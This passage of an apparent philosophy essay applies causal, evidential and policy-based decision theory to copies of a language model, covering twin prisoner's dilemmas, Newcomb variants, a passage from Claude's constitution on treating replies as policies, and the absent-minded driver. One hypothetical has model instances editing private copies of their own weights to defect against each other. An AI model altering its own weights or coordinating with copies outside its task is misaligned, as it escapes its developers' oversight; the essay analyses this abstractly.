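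He admits that it sounds strange to be committed without ever having considered the matter, and that this may be the weak part of his account, though he insists it is the only weak part. He compares it to belief. You have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa, probably without ever asking yourself whether there are any. The problem does not arise in the toxin puzzle, because the scientist asks for an early decision.

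In one way, the idea suits a trained model better than a person, because a deterministic model's weights settle its answer before any instance considers the question. But Spohn treats a decision as a state made up of beliefs, desires and an intention, and his formal theory requires the agent to know which such state it is in when it decides. The only state that both copies share dates from the end of training, when no instance is running to know what state it is in, so the weights can fix an answer without anyone having decided on it.

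The account also does little to help a copy with the wrong weights. Spohn's agent finds that it was committed to taking one box because it is rational, but if copy 1's weights lead it to defect, the copy will deliberate and find that it was committed to defecting.

### Barnett's policy-based theory

Barnett does without an early decision. In *policy-based causal decision theory*, the graph is the one that an ordinary causal decision theorist would draw, and only the place of the intervention changes. The expected utility of an act a is

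EU(a) = Σ_o Cr(o | do(POLICY = π_a)) · U(o)

Here o ranges over the possible outcomes, U(o) is the utility of o, and Cr is the agent's degree of belief. The value π_a means being the kind of agent that does a in the present decision problem, and an agent with that policy is certain to do a. For the copies, the formula gives the familiar policy-level values of 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Copy 1 then cooperates because that act has the higher value.

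Two policies count as different in this formula only if they prescribe different acts in the present problem. Barnett illustrates the reason with a gym membership that costs $600 a year and is worth $550 to you. You get $100 off if you preregistered last year, but you can't remember whether you did, and you think the probability is p. The best plan was to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50. An agent that carried out its part of the best plan would join even if it was sure that it had never preregistered, and would lose $50. Barnett's agent varies only the present act and holds p fixed. Joining is then worth 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50, so it joins if p is more than one half. Likewise, an instance that uses the formula supposes a different answer to this prompt without supposing that it played last week's games differently.

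The policy node also needs a place in time. Barnett's rule places it at the earliest physical thing that implements the decision procedure, which here is the checkpoint. Under this rule, an agent cannot choose how the universe began, and it may control its original source code but not the researcher who wrote it.

The boundary between the policy and what influences it is harder to draw for factors closer to the agent. Barnett considers a brain lesion that makes people likely to smoke and also causes cancer. If the lesion counted as part of the policy, a smoker would seem to control whether she had it. It seems more natural to say that the lesion only influences the policy, but Barnett concedes that where to draw the line in general "appears worryingly arbitrary". With language models, the decoder's settings and the standing instructions that an operator puts before every conversation are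 among the doubtful cases, because they shape the answers but are not in the checkpoint.

Barnett believes that this theory is equivalent to Spohn's, because in both the agent controls a common cause of the act and the prediction. For two copies of a model, though, it matters whether that common cause is a mental event or a file, because the copies deliberate separately but share one checkpoint.

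### An option or only a wish

In *Causal decision theory*, Joyce (2016) sets out the standard dominance argument for informing on your twin in a prisoner's dilemma. Joyce answers proposals like Barnett's by separating the question of what kind of person to become from the question of what to do. Someone who knows that she will meet the predictor next year has good reason to become the kind of person who takes one box, because that will influence the prediction. Once the prediction is made, she should take both boxes, whatever kind of person she is, even if she wishes she had a one-boxer's options.

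The payoffs available to a copy depend on its weights. Copies with cooperating weights could get 1 by cooperating or 2 by defecting, while copies with defecting weights could get −1 by cooperating or 0 by defecting. The cooperators end up richer because they meet other cooperators, but each would get one more point by defecting. In a dialogue about this dispute in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, Chloe, who takes both boxes, objects that it is unfair to compare the riches of people who had different opportunities.

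Barnett accepts that the one-boxers' wealth does not prove them rational, since an agent has to choose from her own point of view. But from that point of view she knows that the prediction reliably matches whatever she chooses, so Barnett thinks she is wrong to hold it fixed while she considers different choices. In deciding what to do in this problem, she also decides what to do in all problems like it, and so she chooses to be, and to have been, the kind of agent who does that.

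A critic can object that agents have policies but do not choose them. Barnett replies that a policy is only a list of decision problems with an act for each, so anyone who is free to choose the act in every problem is free to choose the list.

This reply works only for deterministic copies. If copy 1 samples its answer and its rule is to cooperate 30% of the time, it may well cooperate, but the rule is still 30%, so its answer has not selected an entry in the list. If the copies are deterministic, copy 1's answer does match the entry, but a causal decision theorist can say that the entry produced the answer, so copy 1 has only found out what was on the list. Barnett allows that a supporter of CDT may agree that we choose policies and still think that a policy's consequences, apart from those of the act, are irrelevant to the decision.

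Critics also object that the theory changes the problem. The question was what to do in front of the boxes, and the answer is about what kind of agent it would be good to be. Barnett points out that the theory still ranks acts and changes only how to calculate their value. That is true of the formula, but it does not show that the new calculation is right. The arrows leading out of the policy node all represent ordinary causation, but Joyce's objection is about the lack of an arrow into it from copy 1's deliberation.

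### Control without causation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepts that there is no such arrow but thinks the agent has control anyway. In *Can you control the past?* (2021), he imagines a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy it, move the copy far away, and give both exactly the same inputs. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself.

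An agent that follows CDT takes the thousand. If it is 99% sure that its copy will do the same, it calculates an expected $10,000 from sending the money and $11,000 from taking it. Carlsmith objects that the agent should not expect either amount. Unless a computer malfunctions, it will get a million if it sends the money and a thousand if it doesn't, so it should compare those amounts instead.

Carlsmith gives each copy a whiteboard to show how strong the connection is. Whatever one copy writes on its own board will also be on the other's, and a copy offered ten million dollars to make the boards differ would fail. He thinks the same holds for the past. If the copying takes place on Monday and the choice on Friday, Monday's state already settled the choice, and nobody can causally change that state on Friday. Yet by choosing, the agent decides which choice Monday's state had settled. Carlsmith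 finds this very strange, but he argues that our control over the future is no different in a deterministic world. We can't make the future other than it was going to be, but we still decide what to do.

Joyce can say that cooperating is a good disposition but a bad act. Carlsmith denies that his case is about dispositions. He thinks the reason for sending the money concerns the act itself and is as good after the copying as before.

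He also presents one of the other side's best arguments. A friend who could see inside the closed box in Newcomb's problem would tell you, whatever was in it, that taking both boxes would make you richer. Likewise, a friend who had seen copy 2's answer would tell copy 1 to defect. But the copies get identical inputs, so copy 2 must hear from such a friend too. Both friends always advise defecting, and two copies that follow this advice get nothing.

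The whiteboard example requires strict determinism, which ordinary servers do not provide, though copies choosing between only two acts may still agree most of the time. Carlsmith thinks an agent should still take such correlations into account, but he grants that the case for control is most compelling when the copies match regardless of what they do or why. When they match less closely, the better choice depends on the numbers, and an agent that fully counts the correlation may still do better by defecting, as in the example with 70% and 30% weights.

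### Objections to Carlsmith

Carlsmith sets the mismatched outcomes aside as impossible, but a commenter on the essay, Dweomite, asks in what sense both matching outcomes are possible. If the twins have both defected, then their program defects on this input, and supposing that one of them cooperated contradicts the facts. As when one supposes that a function returns a value it doesn't return, one can then prove both that the other twin would have cooperated and that it would have defected. The outcome in which both twins cooperate is therefore impossible too.

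Before copy 1 decides, it can rule out a mismatch but neither of the matches. That is a good reason to compare only the matches, but it doesn't yet justify speaking of control, because a causal decision theorist can describe copy 1 as about to learn what its weights do.

Dweomite also complains that Carlsmith tells readers to try the experiment and assures them that it will work, although nobody has copied a mind. An engineer can do much of this experiment with a language model by loading one file on two machines, using deterministic software, sending both the same prompt and checking that the answers match. But causal decision theorists also expect the answers to match. They disagree with Carlsmith about what copy 2 would have answered if copy 1 had answered differently, and running unaltered copies can't settle that.

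Another commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, suggests that the agent is the algorithm, not any one instance running it. On this view, copy 1 can influence copy 2 because a single algorithm makes the choice in both. It is hard to say, though, which algorithm that is and which instances are running it. Nesov points out that an instance can lose its influence over the others by thinking too much, since it may end up following a procedure that they do not. A language model's instances share their weights, but two that sample different lines of reasoning may no longer be running the same procedure in any sense that matters to the choice.

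Agents who follow CDT would not solve the problem themselves even if they had the chance to adopt a better policy, as a commenter called dxu explains. Such an agent would rewrite itself to take one box only if the predictor studied it after the rewriting. If the prediction came earlier, it would still take both.

The same thing happens with copies. Suppose two instances of one model get the same prompt, each may edit a private copy of the weights, and the edited models will then play each other. If both reason by CDT, each makes its model defect against the other, because its edit doesn't affect the other's file, and each edited model gets 0. Each would also make its model cooperate with any further copies made from its own edited file, because those copies will inherit the edit. To dxu, this shows that CDT agents can't repair themselves. A causal decision theorist would answer that each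 instance chose the best edit it could, given what the other was going to do.

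## Verdicts in other cases

In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, the two interventions give different verdicts because copy 1's payoff depends on copy 2's answer, which depends on the shared policy. Other situations lack one of these links or add new ones, so the verdicts change.

### Payoffs that add up

Most conversations with a language model do not affect one another. Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same message, and the value of each conversation depends only on its own reply, so the total value is the sum across conversations. Setting one instance's output changes the value of one conversation, while setting the shared policy for that message changes the value of all 1,000 by the same expected amount. The second effect is 1,000 times as large, but both calculations rank the possible replies in the same order.

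In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to think and behave. Its announcement of January 22, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), describes the document as a crucial part of training. In one passage, Anthropic asks Claude to imagine that 1,000 different users have sent a message asking which household chemicals combine into a dangerous gas. Most of them are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude should probably answer. Anthropic writes that because people with many different intentions send messages, "Claude's decisions about how to respond are more like policies than individual choices."

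A request for step-by-step instructions for making such a gas is a different prompt and calls for more hesitation. According to the passage, Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one sender in 1,000, or one in a million, could use them to cause harm. Other tasks are fine even if most senders intend harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

Suppose an answer is worth 1 to each harmless sender and does harm h if it reaches the one sender in 1,000 who would misuse it. A policy of answering all 1,000 senders is worth 999 − h. For a single instance, which can't tell who wrote its message, answering has an expected value of 0.999 − 0.001h. Both are positive if h is below 999. With one bad sender in a million, the limit rises to 999,999. If 600 of the 1,000 senders would misuse the answer but each can do only 0.1 of harm, the policy is worth 400 −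 60 = 340 and a single answer has an expected value of 0.34.

An instance that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and considers only its own reply therefore reaches the same conclusion, using the imagined senders to estimate who wrote the one message it has. Evidential decision theory (EDT) agrees, because if answering is good in one conversation, it is good news that other instances probably answer too. Claude can follow the passage without taking a side on decision theory.

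The agreement fails when the effects of different conversations interact. The constitution mentions one such case, in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. Suppose there are four pieces, each sent to a separate conversation. Each answered piece is worth 1, and a complete set does an expected harm of 10. Answering all four is worth 4 − 10 = −6, and refusing all four is worth 0, so a rule that treats the pieces alike should refuse. An instance that holds the other three replies fixed needs to guess what they are. If it expects three answers, its own reply would complete the set, so it refuses. If it expects refusals, it gains 1 by answering and does no harm. Four instances that all expect the others to refuse will therefore all answer. (A policy that can tell the pieces apart does best by refusing exactly one of them, which is worth 3.)

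Repeated requests also interact. Suppose each instance of a model refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, and someone who needs only one answer tries 1,000 times. For any one instance, there is a 99.996% chance that at least one of the other 999 answers, so its own answer would add almost no harm. If a refusal is judged only by its own effects, a tiny benefit from answering would outweigh it. But a rule that always refuses prevents the harm. Elsewhere in the constitution, Anthropic lists the counterfactual impact of an answer among the things to weigh, with freely available information as the example. This is sensible for facts in a library, but it would go wrong if the information were available only because other instances kept giving it out.

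For a similar reason, Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views. A nudge in one conversation changes little, but Claude talks with so many people that giving all of them the same nudge could have an outsized effect on society.

### A partner that shares the rule only sometimes

In the twin game, both copies always run the same rule. In a variant, an operator is moving its customers to a new model. Copy 1 runs the new model. Its partner runs the new model with probability r, and otherwise runs an older one that cooperates with probability q whatever the new model's policy is. Copy 1 can't tell which partner it has. If the copies are deterministic, the arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of two copies that might share a server, with r as the chance of sharing. Setting the shared rule to cooperate is better than setting it to defect by 2r − 1, so cooperating is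 the better policy when r exceeds one half, whatever q is. With q = 0.5, cooperating is worth 0.7 and defecting 0.3 if r is 0.7, but if r is 0.4, cooperating is worth 0.4 and defecting 0.6. If only copy 1's output is set, defecting is better by one point for every r, even when r is 1.

The threshold is one half because cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If cooperating lowers the player's own payoff by c and raises the other's by b, a shared rule should be to cooperate when r is greater than c/b.

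This threshold assumes that the new model's policy does not affect the older model. Suppose instead that the partner is sometimes a smaller model trained to imitate copy 1's model, and that it is 30 percentage points more likely to cooperate if that model does. If the policy is set before the imitation training, cooperating is better when r + 0.3(1 − r) exceeds one half, which means r must be above about 0.29.

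For deterministic copies, EDT gives the same threshold for cooperating as the policy-level intervention, because learning that copy 1 cooperates raises the probability that its partner cooperates by r. Sampling weakens this evidence. With the earlier 90% and 10% weights, the probability rises by only 0.64r, so EDT recommends cooperating only if r is above 0.78.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends CDT's verdict with a story about two embezzlers, Alice and Sue. Each has arranged for their employer to pay the other $1 million. A last-minute rule change lets each cancel that payment and take $1,000 for herself instead. They cannot communicate, will never meet again, and don't care about each other. Whatever the other does, each gains $1,000 by canceling, but if both cancel, each leaves with $1,000 instead of $1 million.

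With these payoffs, EDT recommends that Alice cooperate if doing so, rather than defecting, raises her probability that Sue cooperates by just a tenth of a percentage point. Neal calculates that if Alice knows as much as she would from watching n earlier players, half of whom cooperated, her own choice shifts that probability by 1/(n + 1). EDT therefore recommends that she cooperate unless she has in effect seen about 1,000 players or more. In the twin game, the shift must exceed one half, so EDT recommends cooperation only if n is less than one.

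Neal argues that this reasoning fails because the prisoner's dilemma has no *individual* predictions. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor examines you. Sue may behave much like Alice, but her behavior predicts equally well what Mary, a third embezzler of the same type, will do. Neal therefore compares the game to an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the closed box contains the million if most people in your population would take only one box. Your choice and theirs are correlated because of shared influences, such as education. Neal thinks people are tempted to reason as if their own choice could affect the others' because these influences are too many and too tangled to picture. If Alice knew exactly what the influences were, she would see that she should defect.

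Neal also finds that if embezzlers from one population are paired at random, those who cooperate leave with $1,000 less on average than those who defect. Cooperators can end up richer if there are several groups with different habits and each embezzler is paired with someone from her own group. But nobody can choose her group, so Neal still recommends defecting.

Copies of a model fit that last arrangement, with each set of weights as a group. Copy 2 is also no more a prediction of copy 1 than of copy 3. A causal decision theorist can therefore extend Neal's argument to copies. But Alice and Sue don't run a shared rule. If someone taught Alice always to cooperate, Sue's behavior wouldn't change, so r is 0 in their case, and intervening on Alice's policy also favors defection. Someone who thinks that copies should cooperate can therefore accept everything Neal concludes about the embezzlers.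 Neal also limits the conclusions to people, noting that a program's state is easy to duplicate and that an AI's correct choice in Newcomb's problem may differ from a human's.

Neal attributes the remaining discomfort about defecting to a moral intuition that goes against the assumption that the players care only about themselves. Dropping that assumption also removes the conflict for copies. If copy 1 values its partner's payoff as much as its own, it should cooperate even if it intervenes only on its own output, because cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. The payoffs then add up across the copies, as they do across separate conversations.

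### A predictor that reads the weights

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor could be a program that analyzes the model's checkpoint and correctly predicts what the model does on the prompt with probability R. (If the predictor runs the model instead, the instance may be inside the prediction, which raises a further question.) The opaque box is full or empty before the instance starts, so setting the instance's output favors taking both boxes by $1,000. Setting the policy also changes what the program finds in the checkpoint. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 × R, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − R) + $1,000, so taking one box is better if R is above 0.5005.

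The policy-level verdict relies on ordinary causation here, because the file affects the reading and the reading affects the box. MacDermott and colleagues note that this is why the updateless version of CDT takes one box in this problem, although it defects against its twin.

However, accuracy is not quite the right measure of such a predictor. Sjölander draws a graph with a node for the agent's decision theory, which has arrows to the act and the prediction. Another node represents everything else the predictor uses, such as age, sex and education. He asks which decision theory would leave people best off on average if a policy-maker could spread it through a whole population, perhaps by education.

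Let x be the small prize and z the large one. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing when agents switch from a theory that takes one box to a theory that takes both. The switch gains x and loses zΔ on average, so taking one box does better when

Δ > x / z

With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001.

Two predictors can be equally accurate and have very different values of Δ. Suppose one reads the weights and is right 99% of the time, so its Δ is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Another sees only the model's name and relies on records of what that model has done before, and it may also be right 99% of the time. But if an engineer puts new weights behind the same name for one game, the second predictor's prediction stays the same, so its Δ is 0 and loading one-boxing weights for that game would lose $1,000.

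Neal describes a human version of prediction from records. A town has Norwegian and Italian residents, who differ in their religion, the books they have read, what they eat and perhaps how they think about boxes. A predictor with access to church lists or library records is right 80% of the time. EDT recommends taking one box, which has an expected value of $800,000, against $201,000 for both. Neal recommends taking both. Intervening at the policy level gives the same answer if it applies to a single resident, since teaching her to take one box would not change her church or her library record. Sjölander's policy-maker instead changes everyone at once. If the predictor kept collecting data, its forecasts would change too, and Δ would be above zero.

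One-boxing can be the better policy even if the weight reader predicts poorly. Suppose a crude program that only inspects the file predicts two-boxing for 52% of files that two-box and 50% of files that one-box. Then Δ is 0.02, and one-boxing files earn $19,000 more on average.

Sjölander also considers theories that choose at random, which matters for models that sample. If a model takes both boxes with probability p, and the predictor then expects two-boxing with probability q(p), the average payoff is

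x·p + z·(1 − q(p))

Increasing p raises average earnings as long as q rises by less than x/z per unit of p. If the predictor reads p accurately from the weights and expects two-boxing only when p is above one half, the best policy is to take both boxes exactly half the time, which earns $1,000,500 on average, $500 more than always taking one box.

Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT when agents' beliefs are correct and the decision theory can affect the payoff only through the act. A predictor that responds to the theory itself violates the second condition.

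### When the prompt shows what is in the box

In *Transparent Newcomb*, both boxes are see-through. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if it predicts that you will take just that box *upon seeing that it is full*. For a language model, seeing the boxes means reading about them in the prompt. Call the two possible prompts "full" and "empty". A policy has an entry for each, and with a 99% reliable predictor the four possible policies have these values:

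| On "full" | On "empty" | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Both boxes | $990,010 |
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | $10,010 |

An instance that has read "full" can take one box for $1,000,000 or both for $1,001,000, so intervening on its output favors taking both. EDT now also favors taking both, because the instance already knows what is in the box and its choice gives no further evidence about the contents.

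Intervening on the policy does not change this verdict if the instance also conditions on its prompt, because it then counts only cases where the box is full, and in those cases a rule of taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. The instance reaches the values in the table only if it is *updateless*, meaning that it chooses its rule as if it had not yet read the prompt.

Whether an agent is updateless is a separate question from whether one copy's policy affects the other's. MacDermott and colleagues describe an updateful version of functional decision theory (FDT), which cooperates with its twin but takes both boxes in Transparent Newcomb. Updateless CDT defects against its twin and takes only one box. In the twin game, conditioning on the prompt makes no difference, because both copies get the same prompt whatever their policy is. In Transparent Newcomb, the policy influences which prompt the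 instance gets, so conditioning on the prompt leaves out the policy's main effect.

The problem only makes sense if the prediction is about a rule. If the predictor forecast whether you would take one box, you could take one box when the million was missing and both when it was there, and the forecast would always be wrong. The graph would contain a cycle, because the act and the prediction would depend on each other. Making the prediction depend on the decision rule removes the cycle, and a predictor that reads a model's weights would work this way.

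MacDermott and colleagues motivate updatelessness by asking what an agent would do if it could bind itself beforehand. CDT and EDT agents would both promise to take one box on seeing the million, because this raises their expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. An agent that acts as it would have promised to act gets the same expected winnings without needing the chance to promise. The critic replies that the instance reading "full" has the million whatever it does, and no longer has a reason to leave $1,000 behind.

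Barnett accepts that policy-based agents sometimes act like this, and defends it using a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. An armed robber threatens to shoot a parent's children, and will leave witnesses alive only if he is sure that nobody will report his car. The parent takes a drug that causes temporary madness, so threats no longer work, and the robber flees. Once he has gone, an agent who follows CDT would want to write down the license plate. Barnett's agent would not, even if the drug has worn off, because leaving it unrecorded was part of the best plan. Barnett sees this willingness to keep earlier assurances as an advantage, while a causal decision theorist would see a missed chance to catch the robber.

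A deployed model may also face fake games, because anyone can write the prompt "full". Suppose that in these games there is no predictor and someone fills the box whatever the model's policy is. Compared with taking both boxes, taking one box on "full" gains an average of $979,010 in each real game and loses $1,000 in each fake one. It is the better rule if more than about one game in 980 is real.

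### A flaw that shows in the output

In the last case, a common cause produces both an output and a separate harm, as in the usual example of a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. Suppose a bug in the training data makes a model likely to end its replies to some prompt x with a short summary, and also makes it misread dates on invoices in other conversations. The summary has a value of 1 because users like it, and the date errors, which the summary does not cause, have a value of −10.

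Weights with the flaw add the summary 90% of the time, and clean weights add it 10% of the time. An instance that considers both kinds equally likely therefore has a 90% chance of being flawed if it adds the summary and a 10% chance if it doesn't. EDT values adding the summary at 1 − 9 = −8 and leaving it out at −1, so it recommends leaving it out. If we set the instance's output, the chance of a flaw stays at 50%, so adding the summary is worth 1 − 5 = −4 and leaving it out is worth −5. Setting the rule Π(x) gives the same values, because it cuts the arrow from the weights to that rule and does not change whether the model misreads dates.

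In the twin game, learning what the policy does gave the same payoffs as setting it. Here the payoffs differ because the weights also affect them through the invoices. Barnett uses the smoking version to argue that an agent should choose policies by their effects, not by what they indicate. Being the kind of person who smokes is evidence of the lesion but does not cause it.

The argument is less straightforward for a model if the policy node is the checkpoint, as it seems to be in Barnett's theory. A smoker's lesion is separate from her policy, but a model's flaw is in the same file as its policy. Suppose a developer is choosing between a typical flawed file, worth 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, and a typical clean file, worth 0.1. She should release the clean file, which usually leaves the summary out. An instance that thought of itself as choosing between these files would leave the summary out too.

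That would be a mistake, because leaving out the summary does not repair the dates. The best file is a clean one that always adds the summary, worth 1. A developer who penalized summaries in training might change only the rule at x. A flawed model would then keep its flaw but lose the visible sign of it, and would be worth −10 instead of −9.1. An instance deciding whether to add a summary determines at most the rule at x, so even someone who thinks it chooses that rule has no reason to count the date errors in its decision.

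It is also unclear whether an instance that reasons carefully could be in this position. In Sjölander's model of the smoking case, the decision theory and beliefs of an agent who follows CDT or EDT fully determine what the agent does. If everyone followed one of these theories, and the lesion affected neither the theory nor the beliefs, the lesion would have no influence on smoking. Likewise, an instance that added the summary only because it had calculated that this was better would add it whether its weights were clean or flawed. Its output would be no evidence about the flaw, and EDT would also value adding the summary at −4 and leaving it out at −5. The conflict can arise only if the flaw affects the instance's reasoning or bypasses it.

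Neal objects to EDT in cases where the conflict does arise. Suppose an engineer offers to tell the instance, for a fee of 0.5, whether its weights are flawed. Once the instance knows, EDT recommends adding the summary either way, because the output no longer gives it evidence about the flaw. If accepting the offer is not itself a sign of the flaw, the instance expects −4.5 with the information and −5 without it, so EDT tells it to pay. It could have had −4 by adding the summary straight away. Neal finds this clearly irrational. Ahmed replies to a similar argument by saying that an agent faces different problems before and after getting the information, so there is nothing wrong with choosing differently in each.

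### The five cases side by side

The table gives the better option under each intervention, with its value first and the value of the alternative second.

| Case | Set one copy's output | Set the shared policy |
|---|---|---|
| A question that one sender in 1,000 would misuse, with a harm of 100 | Answer (0.899 against 0) | Answer (899 against 0, over 1,000 conversations) |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a partner that shares the rule 70% of the time | Defect (better by 1) | Cooperate (0.7 against 0.3) |
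| Newcomb's problem with a weight reader that is right 99% of the time | Both boxes (better by $1,000) | One box ($990,000 against $11,000) |
| Transparent Newcomb, after reading "full" | Both boxes ($1,001,000 against $1,000,000) | One box if the copy ignores what it has read ($990,010 against $11,000), both boxes if it does not |
| A flaw that prompts a summary and also causes date errors | Add the summary (−4 against −5) | Add it when setting Π(x) (−4 against −5), but choose the clean file, which usually omits it, when setting W (0.1 against −9.1) |

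## When an instance does not know which copy it is

Copies of a model often work toward a single goal, as when an operator runs one model several times on the same job. Even without the opposed payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, intervening on one instance's output can lead to different advice than intervening on the shared policy. If the copies get identical prompts, an instance can't tell which copy it is, so it doesn't know whose output it would be setting.

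Game theorists have studied this as a problem about memory. A game has *imperfect recall* if a player can lose information it once had. An instance that can't see what another instance saw or did is much like a person who has forgotten it. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) suggest in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* that it can be useful to treat the many instances of one program as a single agent.

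### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0 to him. The second leads home and is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. An operator could set up the same game for a model by running one instance and, if it answers "continue", running a second on the same prompt.

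The driver can't plan to do different things at the two exits, so he needs one rule for both. Let p be the probability that he continues whenever he reaches an exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so the rule is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Always continuing earns 1, always exiting earns 0, and tossing a coin at each exit earns 1.25 on average. The highest average payoff is 4/3, which the driver gets by continuing with probability p = 2/3, where the slope of the average payoff, 4 − 6p, is zero. Randomizing helps because it is his only way to continue at one exit and leave at the next. Deterministic copies can't do this, so they earn at most 1.

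So the driver in the bar should plan to continue with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein ask whether he will still want to follow this plan when he reaches an exit.

### One rule, two decisions

An *influence diagram* is a causal graph with special nodes for decisions and payoffs. In the mechanised graphs of Hammond and colleagues, every decision has its own rule node. But the driver's graph needs a single rule node, Π, with arrows to both D1, his decision at the first exit, and D2, his decision at the second. His payoff U depends on both decisions, though D2 matters only if D1 is "continue".

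Setting Π changes both decisions and gives 4p − 3p². Local surgery is harder to apply, because it could act on D1 or on D2, and the driver doesn't know which of them he is deciding. He has to average over the two, using his *self-locating probabilities*, which are his degrees of belief about where he is. The value of an act a is then

P(first) × E[U | do(D1 = a)] + P(second) × E[U | do(D2 = a), D1 = continue]

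If he follows the plan, every trip reaches the first exit and on average two in three reach the second. Three in five of his visits to an exit are therefore to the first, so it is natural for him to give probability 3/5 to being there.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that the example contains a paradox. In their view, a driver at one exit controls only what he does there and has to take his behavior at the other exit as given, which is local surgery. Suppose he plans to continue with probability 2/3 and expects to follow that plan at the other exit. He then has a 0.6 probability of being at the first exit and a 0.4 probability of being at the second. Leaving the highway gives him 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second, so he expects 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing gives him an expected 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 from the first exit and 1 from the second, so he expects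 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Since the two are equal, he gains nothing by departing from his plan.

He would not be content with any other plan. With a rule p, he makes 1 + p visits per trip on average, so the probability that he is at the first exit is 1/(1 + p). Continuing now, instead of leaving, then gains him

(4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

This is positive if p is below 2/3, so he would want to continue more often. It is negative if p is above 2/3, so he would want to continue less often.

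The argument works only if the driver can choose at random. Suppose he can only plan to continue at every exit or to leave at every exit. If he plans to continue, he is equally likely to be at either exit, and leaving now is worth 2 while continuing is worth 1. If he plans to leave, he must be at the first exit, and continuing just once would get him home. Under local surgery, he should abandon whichever plan he has. The same problem arises for deterministic copies, but intervening on their shared policy favors continuing, which is worth 1, over leaving, which is worth 0.

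Piccione and Rubinstein did not accept that local surgery is the only sensible reading. In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask what "mysterious psychic process" leads a driver to believe that a change of mind now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. An evidential decision theorist would ask the same question of copy 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. Piccione and Rubinstein do not claim to have resolved the paradox, and they think several ways of reasoning about the driver are reasonable.

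### Changing the rule but keeping the odds

The paradox appears when the driver revises his rule for the present exit and any later one but keeps his belief that he is at the first exit with probability 3/5. He then scores a new rule p as

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

The driver seems to gain by continuing less often, since the score is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. But a driver who uses p = 1/3 at every exit averages only 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 per trip.

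The formula counts payoffs from the second exit twice. The first term already includes them for trips that get that far, and the second term adds them again. Since leaving is the right choice at the second exit, the double counting makes leaving look too attractive.

The belief is also out of date, because 3/5 is correct only under the old rule. With p = 1/3, three visits in four are to the first exit. If the driver repeats the calculation with 3/4, he gets p = 1/2, and further repetitions converge to p = 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that this is the only rule he would not revise after updating his belief to match it, yet it earns just 1.19 on average. Updating the belief along with the rule does not help either. The score then equals twice the payoff per trip divided by the number of visits, so for the same payoff, a rule that leads to more visits scores lower. The score is highest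 at p = 0.53, which earns 1.28.

Revising the rule from the present exit onward makes sense if the driver can actually do it. In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein describe a driver whose program, at each exit, either stays in place or is replaced by another program that handles this exit and any later one. Suppose he normally continues with probability 2/3 and, at each exit, has a 10% chance of switching to a program that continues with probability 1/3. He then averages 1.36, slightly more than with the best fixed rule. The switch acts as a kind of memory, because a change at the first exit still applies at the second. Ordinary instances of a model have no such mechanism.

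### Which beliefs fit which intervention

Philosophers disagree about self-locating probabilities in general. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a sleeper wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she cannot remember an earlier awakening. *Thirders* think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, because one awakening in three follows heads. The driver's 3/5 comes from the same reasoning. *Halvers* say 1/2, because she knew she would wake in either case and has learned nothing.

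*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) uses a bet to show that someone can be right to revise a probability on reaching an exit, even one he was sure to reach. A passenger rides in a car that leaves the highway at each of two exits with probability 1/2. At the start, the chance that it will pass both is 1/4. A passenger at an exit who can't tell which one it is should put the chance at 1/3. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both is a bad buy at the start. But someone who buys one at every exit the car reaches gains $5 per trip on average, because she holds two tickets on the trips when the car passes both.

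A bet adapted from Piccione and Rubinstein shows how beliefs and interventions have to match. Each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a bet that wins $1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. If she takes it every time, she loses 45 cents on average, because on tails she wakes twice and loses $2. A thirder who considers only the present bet expects to lose 30 cents and refuses. A halver who does the same expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But a halver who assumes she will give the same answer at every awakening expects 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $2 = −$0.45 and refuses.

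The general result is due to Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who built on Piccione and Rubinstein's work. Tewolde and colleagues explain that thirding fits causal decision theory (CDT), which considers a change to a single act. Halving fits evidential decision theory (EDT), under which the agent supposes that it acts the same way at every point it can't tell apart from the current one. With either pairing, the best plan made beforehand is still acceptable when the time comes to act, but it may not be if the pairings are swapped.

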